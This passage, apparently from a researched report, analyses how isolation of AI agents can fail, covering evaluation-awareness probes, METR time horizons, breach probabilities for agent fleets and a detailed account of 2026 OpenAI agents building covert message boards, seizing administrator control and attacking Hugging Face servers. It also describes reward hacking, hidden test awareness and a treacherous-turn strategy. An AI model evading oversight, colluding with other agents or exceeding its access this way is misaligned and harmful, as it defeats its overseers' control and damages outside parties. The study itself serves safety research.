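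If that forecast were right, it would be encouraging evidence that isolation fails gradually. But it can't hold indefinitely, because the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5. The paper's text also names only ten models in the four families it analyses, so the curve may rest on fewer than 15 points. The researchers excluded the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, citing earlier work suggesting that Qwen had seen some benchmark questions in training. Their largest Gemma model was also an outlier.

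Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of probe and the same test prompts on 11 models, including more sizes of Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, a question that random guessing would get right half the time.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
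|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
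| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The Qwen scores go up, down and partly up again, and the Gemma scores fall as the models grow. With 400 prompts, each probe score has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models means little. The drop from 0.79 to 0.69 and the decline in Gemma look too big to be noise. (The smallest Llama model gave a usable answer only 60% of the time, which makes its accuracy figure less reliable.)

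Manek attributes the disagreement mainly to sparse sampling. A line through one or two sizes from each family can look smooth even when the trend within each family is uneven. That explains only part of the disagreement, since Chaudhary and colleagues had five sizes of Gemma 3. Leaving out Qwen probably mattered more. Manek checked for signs that the models had memorised this particular set of prompts and found none. This weakens the case for excluding Qwen, but the models could still be loosely familiar with writing about AI tests. The studies also used different generations of Gemma, and Manek's Gemma 2 need not follow the same trend as Gemma 3.

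More seriously, a probe may be detecting the format of a prompt rather than the model's awareness of being tested. Benchmark questions tend to look alike, with numbered options and tidy wording, while real users write more loosely. For *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote real user requests in the style of a benchmark. A standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It also recognised none of the test prompts written as conversation.

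Devbunova then trained a probe on examples that mixed format and purpose, so that format no longer predicted the answer. Its error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and it correctly identified all of the conversational test prompts. So the model may well have represented something beyond format. But those conversational prompts all came from a single dataset, and the new probe could have learned that dataset's style. If probes mostly track format, a curve of probe scores against model size shows how clearly models represent a benchmark's format, and a developer can't use it to predict when an agent will see through a realistic disguise.

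Researchers can also ask models to sort transcripts instead of using probes. Devbunova cites a 2025 experiment in which Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models this task. The models scored about 0.83, compared with roughly 0.92 for people. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. Scores rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size.

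Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made a bigger difference, raising scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Having the model reason at length before answering did not reliably improve scores. Format again explained much of the result. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated format from purpose, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had looked like good detectors fell to about chance.

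Other evidence points to training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed two Olmo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, through successive stages of training. The distinction between tests and ordinary use was already present in the raw models. It became clearer when the developers trained the models on example answers and then stayed about the same.

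For a developer relying on isolation, the effect of training matters more than the dispute about the power law. Outsiders can often see each step up in model size. But a change in the training recipe may produce a model of the same size that interprets its circumstances quite differently, and even a correct law relating awareness to size would not predict that difference.

The open-weight models in these studies are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, for which there is less public evidence. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document about an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The evaluator did not trust its results because the model had so often said it was being tested. This case doesn't show whether that awareness developed gradually or suddenly.

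*AwarenessBench* (2026) covers 15 cognitive functions in 18 models, and some of the functions related to self-awareness did not rise with the overall score. Treating awareness as one quantity could therefore mislead. A developer might see a general measure rise slowly and miss a faster change in the ability that a particular barrier depends on.

### Representing a fact, stating it and acting on it

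In Manek's table, the two Qwen models with the highest probe scores did no better than chance when asked. They seem to have had information about the prompt that did not show up in their answers. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open-weight models. Their probes distinguished tests from ordinary use in all six, with scores above 0.7. They then gave the models a thousand questions from an honesty benchmark and had another model check the responses for any sign that the model answering suspected a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no such sign.

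The probe's rating of how test-like a prompt was barely predicted whether models mentioned testing. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no better than with a random direction in place of the probe. That could mean that models often represent a suspicion without stating it, or that the probe measures something other than the suspicion they state. Pushing activations towards the "test" side of the probe's direction made mentions of testing more common in three of the four models steered this way, so the direction has some connection with what those models write. Either way, an agent that never mentions a hidden fact may still have worked it out.

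An agent that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance by about 5 percentage points on average, and adding that the situation was real lowered it by about 6. If the models had just behaved better when they thought they were being tested, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, by 30 points in one. The framing changed behaviour, but a developer could not have predicted the direction just from knowing that a model suspected a test.

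Across all the experiments, six measures related to evaluation awareness showed a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs. Models that were better at spotting tests were less easily swayed by the framing of harmful requests. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted the other measures. In one model, rewording the questions cut the accuracy of its answers from 58% to 34%, but a probe on the same reworded questions still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly.

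So an agent under isolation may represent the hidden fact well before it acts on it. Until it does, isolation works in practice, but the developer is relying on the agent's failure to use what it has. A more capable model could start using it without learning anything new. Berglund and colleagues saw a version of this with their chatbots. Given enough data, even their smallest models could recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but the larger models were better at putting them into practice.

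Another of their experiments shows how quickly training can make a model act on a fact it had learned but not used. They trained one copy of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, on all the chatbot descriptions and another on all but those about Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was up to one point for a positive tone, plus a hidden bonus of ten points for writing in German. The prompt was in English and mentioned neither German nor the bonus.

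The version that had never read about Pangolin did not find the bonus and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. The other had the knowledge it needed from the start. It began trying German and, within 500 training steps, used it in 88% of its reviews, for an average reward of 9.16. The researchers built the bonus to be discoverable in this way, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often this would happen by accident. But a developer who had tested the second version before the last stage of training would have seen it mostly fail to act on what it had read, and might have taken this for ignorance.

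## How could steady gains in capability cause a sudden failure?

Steady gains can cause a sudden failure when a breach requires an agent to pass some threshold, because its ability can rise for a long time below the threshold without a breach. The belief threshold in the hidden-checker example worked this way. A large fleet of agents can also fail suddenly without a threshold, since one rare success among thousands of attempts may be enough.

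### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden jumps in capability since 2022, when Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities" in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that smaller models did no better than guessing on certain tasks, such as multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks, while models past a certain size did much better. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues concluded in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might also appear suddenly as developers built larger models.

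In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for exactly correct answers. A model adding large numbers might get more of the digits right as it grows, but still score zero until it gets all of them. Measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, often improved smoothly on the same tasks.

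*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises slowly with model size but the test shows only whether that score exceeds a pass mark. The test result can jump from 0 to 1 without any jump in the score.

Later work partly supports both papers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in a model's error on single examples, and in its internal representations during a single training run.

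*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models learn many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the sum of these small jumps looks like a smooth curve. If that is right, a developer could watch a model's overall score climb steadily and get no warning that it is about to gain the one skill that a particular barrier depends on the model not having. The paper also found that changing the activity of a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, could bring out a capability before it arose naturally. So an ability may be nearly complete inside a model that still fails every test of it.

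### A breach is often all-or-nothing

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a seemingly sudden gain in capability can look gradual when measured with a finer metric. Such a metric helps a developer forecast a breach, but the breach itself can still be sudden because partial success often has no effect. An agent that has almost reached an outside computer has not affected it, and an agent that has almost worked out how to message its neighbours has told them nothing.

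The breach rate rises more sharply when an agent's performance varies less between runs. Suppose that getting past a barrier takes ten points of some skill, and that each new model averages one point more than the last. If performance has a standard deviation of half a point, models averaging 8, 9, 10 and 11 points breach the barrier in about 0.003%, 2%, 50% and 98% of runs. If the standard deviation is three points, the same four models breach it in about 25%, 37%, 50% and 63% of runs. Developers want consistent agents for other reasons, but they get much less warning before a consistent agent starts breaching the barrier regularly than they would with an erratic one.

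The chance of a breach also rises more steeply when an agent must complete several steps in a row, for example five steps with the same chance of success at each.

| Success at each step | Success at all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% adds 14 percentage points to the overall rate, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. With more steps, the overall rate rises later and more steeply.

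This assumes that the first mistake ends the attempt. If the agent can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, a 70% chance per step becomes 91%, and the overall success rate rises from 17% to 62%. A new model that had learned to recover from mistakes could therefore breach the barrier over three times as often as its predecessor, even if it were no better at any step on the first try.

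### Ability measured in hours

Estimating when isolation might fail requires a measure of capability that grows at a known rate. The usual choice is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure at METR. METR times people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the agent try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the result describes how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it works alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

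Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR used a larger set of tasks and estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which the calculations below use.

Capability gains may be speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence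 METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If gains are faster, the curves below would keep their shape but span fewer months.

Horizon estimates are also very imprecise for recent models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent rate. METR later labelled any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks.

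Each doubling of a model's time horizon also doesn't mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to expect difficulty to rise evenly with length on tasks longer than those now available, so a doubling in that range might bring a model barely closer to a barrier or take it most of the way through.

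### A thousand agents against a 16-hour barrier

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple account of why agents fail on long tasks. The agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. The chance that an agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *T* is 0.5 raised to the power *T*/*h*, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. One possible reason is that long tasks are chains of subtasks and the agent must complete all of them, as in the five-step example.

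Suppose a skilled person would need 16 hours to get past a barrier, and a developer runs 1,000 agents that each make one independent attempt.

| 50% horizon | One agent succeeds | At least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0015% | 1.5% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 6% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 hours | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| 16 hours | 50% | Over 99.9% |

The fleet goes from probably safe to almost certainly breached in the first doubling, which takes about four months. By then, a single agent still fails to breach isolation more than 99% of the time. A developer who tested 100 agents with a two-hour horizon would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing any breach.

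This illustrative arithmetic treats a breach like one of METR's tasks, where the agent has clear instructions and a reason to try, but most agents in a real fleet would be busy with their work. If only one in 100 tried, the fleet's chance of a breach at a two-hour horizon would be about 4%, and the sudden rise would come one doubling of the horizon later.

### Does success really fall away that fast?

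If an agent's failure rate is constant, its 80% horizon should be a little under a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's results, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is close given the noise. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant failure rate, as in Ord's model, its 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half.

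Opus 4.5's success rate declined much more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts. Its odds of success were 4:1 at 27 minutes and 1:1 at its horizon, which is nearly 11 times as long. That is about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling divided the odds by roughly 1.5 (a fall of 0.41 in the log-odds, the scale METR uses to fit its curve). If the same slope continued, Opus 4.5 would succeed about one time in six on a task 16 times its horizon, compared with one time in 65,536 under Ord's model.

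Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts a new analysis in which an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. The analysis adds a shape parameter *k* to the formula, making the success rate 0.5 raised to the power (*T*/*h*)ᵏ. A *k* of 1 gives the constant rate, and the fitted values for AI agents cluster around 0.6.

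Here is the 16-hour barrier again, for a single agent on each of the three curves.

| 50% horizon | Constant rate | Declining rate (*k* = 0.6) | Slope of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0015% | 2.6% | 16.5% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the flattest curve, a very small test would probably give the developer an early warning. Ten agents with a one-hour horizon would have an 84% chance of producing at least one breach, compared with 23% at the declining rate and practically zero at the constant rate. The breach rate on the flattest curve takes 16 months to climb from 16.5% to 50%, which is gradual for almost any team.

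But the flattest curve can't hold at very low success rates. It implies that a model with a horizon of about four seconds would complete a 16-hour task once in 256 attempts, which anyone who used the models of that era would find implausible. The slope must get steeper somewhere. METR's tasks can't show where, because successes that rare hardly ever occur in a test with a few runs per task.

A fleet falls in exactly that range. With *k* at 0.6, the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents gets through the barrier rises from 1.5% to 98% as the horizon grows from about 9 minutes to 30. At the recent pace of growth, that takes a little under seven months, compared with four for the constant rate, and it happens while the agents look far too weak to be a concern. The flatter curve gives a developer with a handful of agents more warning, but for a developer with 1,000 it mainly makes the first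 breach happen earlier.

The shape of the low-probability tail therefore matters more than average capability for predicting a sudden failure. The agents in the table's three columns all have the same 50% horizon, but their chances at a one-hour horizon differ by a factor of about 10,000. The tail is also what researchers know least about. Ord notes that METR's curve and the one with the declining rate fit the data about equally well, yet the task lengths they give for a 99% success rate differ twentyfold. That comparison concerns the high-reliability end of the curve, but he gives the same warning about very long tasks.

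### One barrier is not an average

An agent's average success rate across many tasks can change gradually even if its success rate on each task changes sharply. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time. Likewise, a success rate of one in six on very long tasks might mean that the agent reliably solves one task in six and never solves the others.

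*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve alone can't settle this. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve could come from tasks that each have their own constant failure rate. Opus 4.5 meets that condition, since its 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. His withdrawal may have been premature for single tasks, even though a constant rate clearly doesn't describe the average.

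A developer who relies on isolation often has one barrier, or one design copied everywhere. The average escape rate across many different barriers might rise slowly for years while the developer's own barrier holds every time, until a new model gets through it easily.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If tasks differ a lot, two runs of one task will agree more often than their average success rate would suggest. Zhao applied this method to METR's public data and estimated, for the typical leading model, a *k* of about 2 on the newer set of tasks and 2.5 on the older one. Values above 1 mean that success on a given task falls faster than it would with a constant failure rate. If a doubled horizon also stretches the curve for each task by a factor of two (an assumption added here), a *k* of 2 would take the fleet of 1,000 from 1.5% to 98% in about two months.

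The estimate is fragile. It depends on assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten leading models on the newer set showed a *k* clearly above 1. Human time may also be only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Testing the same task at several lengths would help, but METR's data don't include that.

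Agreement between runs also undermines the assumption that 1,000 agents make 1,000 independent attempts. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. This happened in 83% of the sets of runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and had the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts.

If all the copies succeed or fail together, a fleet of 1,000 is no more likely to produce a breach than one agent, and the 98% in the earlier table would shrink to 0.4%. But when a breach came, every copy would be capable of it. Correlation therefore makes the first breach less likely but the jump that follows larger. Real fleets fall between full correlation and independence, and agents working on different jobs with different instructions are presumably less alike than repeated runs of one test.

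### When one agent tells the others

So far we have assumed that each agent must get through the isolation by itself. If agents can communicate, the important number is *R*, the average number of other agents that each informed agent recruits to use what it has learned.

When *R* is below one, the chain dies out. A single discovery reaches 1/(1 − *R*) agents on average, including the discoverer, which is 2 agents when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. When *R* is above one, the chain can grow until it runs short of agents to recruit, though some chains still die out early by chance. In the standard epidemic model, where contacts are random, a chain that takes off reaches about 18% of the fleet when *R* is 1.1 and 58% when it is 1.5.

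*R* can cross one without any abrupt change in the agents. Suppose each informed agent's message reaches 30 others. If 3% of readers understand and act on it, *R* is 0.9 and a typical discovery involves ten agents. If a somewhat better model raises the share to 5%, *R* is 1.5 and more than half of a fleet of 1,000 may act on a discovery.

The developer can also cross the threshold without changing the model, by running more agents. When every agent can read the same message board, each message reaches more agents as the fleet grows. If one reader in 1,000 acts on a message, *R* is about 0.6 with 600 agents and 1.2 with 1,200, roughly the number of agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. In a test on a smaller fleet, every outbreak would have died out. Developers usually measure capability by testing single agents, which does not measure *R*.

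### From reflexes to goals

The calculations so far also assume that agents try to breach isolation. The breach rate is the share of runs in which an agent tries, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. Capability mostly affects whether an attempt succeeds, while how often an agent tries depends on what kind of drive it has.

A drive can be like a reflex, in that a cue triggers it and it doesn't adapt. Sonnet 4.5's early stopping looked like this. It went away when Cognition changed the advertised limit, and the model showed no sign of looking for another reason to finish. Greenblatt's experience with Opus 4.5 also suggests a reflex, since the model usually admitted to unfinished work as soon as he asked. An agent trying to deceive him would presumably have kept claiming the work was finished.

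A drive can also be a goal, but only in the sense that the agent adjusts its behaviour to reach the same result by another route. An agent that aimed for a high score from a grader would treat the grader's identity as useful to know. If developers removed that information from the instructions, the agent might look for it elsewhere.

Isolation works very well when an agent's behavior is a reflex triggered by a cue. The agent won't search for the cue if it's missing, so hiding it can keep working through several generations of smarter models. But if the agent is pursuing a goal, isolation works only as long as the agent can't get around it.

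An agent that starts to seek hidden information to serve a goal, rather than by reflex, becomes more dangerous even if its ability stays the same. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts to get hidden information, but stumbles into an attempt in only one run out of 1,000. The breach rate is 0.02%. If further training gives the agent a goal that the information serves, and it tries in half its runs, the rate rises 500-fold to 10% with no gain in ability. The ability had built up over earlier generations, and the developers had no reason to notice because the agents rarely used it.

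It is unclear whether such a change would itself be abrupt. Redwood Research warns that motivations learned in training may become more coordinated during deployment, which describes a drift that could take a while. But reinforcement learning can change behaviour quickly, at least when researchers set up a reward for the change, as in the film-review experiment. There are also many stages between a fixed habit and a flexible goal. For example, an agent might adapt to a changed instruction but never think of looking in another file. If drives pass through those stages one at a time and developers test for them, attempts should gradually become more common.

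### Waiting for a better chance

An agent with a goal might also cooperate while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it corrected or shut down, and then stop cooperating once it is strong enough to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The agent's good record before the turn is no evidence of good intentions, since a well-meaning agent would behave the same way.

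Suppose an agent would lose nine times as much from a failed escape as it would gain from a successful one. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 90%. As models improve, that chance might rise from 10% to 50% to 85% without a single attempt. If the next model's chance passed 90%, it would try to escape and would nearly always succeed. In the five-step and time-horizon calculations, a few breaches happen early. Here there would be none, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the barrier works.

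The argument assumes that the agent keeps the same goal from one run to the next, judges its own chances of success well, and cares about results it may not be around to see. Isolation makes each of these less likely. An agent that loses its memory tonight gains nothing from waiting until next year, unless it values what a successor will do. Copies that can't communicate also can't agree on when to act.

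A large fleet also makes waiting harder. If each copy has a 0.5% chance of overestimating its prospects and trying too soon, 1,000 copies have a 99% chance of at least one premature attempt. Running many copies therefore makes a rare blunder likely, as well as a rare success. A failed attempt helps the developer only if someone notices it and takes it seriously.

Strategic waiting therefore seems a weaker reason to expect sudden failure in today's agents than fleet size or sharing, which require no planning.

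### What keeps failure gradual

Several factors make failure more gradual. One is that agents do different kinds of work behind barriers of different difficulty, which won't all fail with the same model. For example, a developer might have five barriers that would take a skilled person 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 hours to get past. Each might fail abruptly, but a fourfold gain in horizon takes about eight months at recent rates, so the failures would be spread over more than two and a half years. The small jumps would again add up to a smooth trend. This protects only developers whose barriers really differ, because five copies of one barrier would fail together.

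Some breaches are also partial. An agent can guess roughly what a project is for, or suspect that its advertised token limit is wrong without knowing the true one. Partial leaks cause small changes in behaviour that a developer might notice before the agent works out the rest. They are more likely with context isolation than with a sandbox, where an action usually either reaches an outside system or doesn't.

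Agents are also unreliable. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do on real work. He draws on figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, agents could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure, which includes his own upward adjustment for unclear or impossible assignments, grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

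If breaches resemble messy real work more than tidy test problems, the relevant horizon is shorter and takes more than four months to double, which would make every timetable above longer. This is less reassuring for fleets, because an 80% horizon measures the tasks an agent completes reliably, and a fleet's first breach requires only one agent to get lucky.

Skill at escaping a sandbox could improve faster than skill at inferring the goal of a task, so a developer who relies on both sandboxing and hiding the goal may see them fail at different times. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found models remain weaker at work requiring judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. An agent trying to reach another computer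 gets similar feedback because it can see whether the connection worked, but an agent trying to infer the purpose of its task usually gets none.

Repairs can also keep failure gradual if they cut breaches faster than the growing horizon adds them. On the flattest of the three curves, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of a breach by about 1.5, so a team that closes half of the leaks in that time will see fewer breaches than before. With a constant failure rate, the doubling from one hour to two multiplies the breach rate by 256. A team that closes nine out of ten leaks over those four months still has about 26 times as many breaches as before.

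## What happened when OpenAI's isolated agents found one another in 2026?

Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages in May 2026. In July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the agents' conduct from transcripts and messages, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, is also the user who struggled to get Opus 4.5 to finish its work.

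OpenAI's account goes back to April, while the independent account deals almost entirely with 7 to 13 July. The description of May and June below therefore relies on OpenAI's account.

### Two months of precursors

OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they all installed software from one internal service that OpenAI had let them share. OpenAI dates the first file that an agent wrote there to 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on documents the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, failed to reach the internet through the service, and accidentally left a file behind.

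Four days later an agent on another task needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note asking for it. On 13 May other agents began to find such notes and add their own. The agents created this first message board using only the access they already had, without exploiting a security flaw.

By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. By 17 June agents were exchanging messages on a second copy of the service. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service.

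The alert came a day later, on 27 June. The on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the wider network, but they let the evaluation continue. The agents' traffic brought the service down late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and had a rebuilt version running on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the old messages. Some staff had seen the message board more than a week earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or its significance at this point.

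Rebuilding the service could not change what models had already learned. While the old board and the unintended internet access existed, OpenAI was training an internal research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI's report gives no start date for that training, but agents running on the model took part in the events of 26 June, so some version was in use by then.

OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning from one of the training runs behind it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. A developer tracking only the overall rate would have missed that rise. Agents also probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and some earned reward for it.

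### A new board within three days

The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The first three recorded attempts to reach the internet through it failed. A later attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild. With the original service, 36 days had passed between the first file and the first successful attempt to reach the internet through it.

The two cases are hard to compare directly because agents in the spring had stumbled on the service during ordinary training tasks, whereas in July a large fleet was working on cybersecurity problems with some safeguards switched off. But OpenAI points out that the agents behind the new board had trained while the old one existed, and it suspects they learned in training to look for such channels. If so, deleting the messages would have left that tendency in the model's weights.

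OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models for the new ExploitGym evaluation and gave some agents budgets large enough to run for days. Wijk and colleagues give both 7 and 8 July as the start date, and their earliest transcript begins at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. A small message board appeared on the afternoon of 8 July. The main one followed that night, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked whether anyone had an idea.

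Three hours after that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

The board gained 53 agents in the first three hours and only 23 in the next three, so its growth was not a simple chain reaction. Many more arrived when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. The board was available to any agent that looked for it, so its membership depended partly on how many agents OpenAI started.

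The board also gave the agents a memory that outlasted their own runs. About ten hours after it opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it its notes. The second agent then sent hundreds of work assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI had wanted each agent to work alone and start from nothing, but this one shared channel let them assign each other work and pass on their notes.

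### From one discovery to hundreds of attackers

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they wanted to know how OpenAI would score them and hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found a way into several users' accounts and reported this on the board. At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data.

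Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the effort against Hugging Face. The share began to climb steeply by 06:00 and went above 90%. At about 16:00 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and others followed. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

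How widespread the attack was depends heavily on which agents one counts.

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the evaluation | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the board by 13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The first two percentages come from dividing the published counts, taking "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000. The third comes from Wijk and colleagues, who add that some of these agents may have taken part only briefly. This third percentage describes agents already involved with the board, so it doesn't measure the chance that an isolated agent will attack someone. A random sample of 20 agents from the whole evaluation would have had at most a 50% chance of including any attackers.

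At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect an outside process rather than exhausted budgets. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the stop was not a deliberate response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Because of the sudden stop, nobody can tell from this case how far the activity would have spread or whether it would have faded by itself.

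Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, the day after a separate alert about its internal systems. In the episode behind that alert, agents running on a different internal model found material that the previous week's agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator control of the software service, without needing live contact with the earlier agents.

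### Impossible tasks and helpful peers

ExploitGym gives an agent a known flaw in a program and asks it to build a working attack on that program. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be done in the intended way. No model at OpenAI had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

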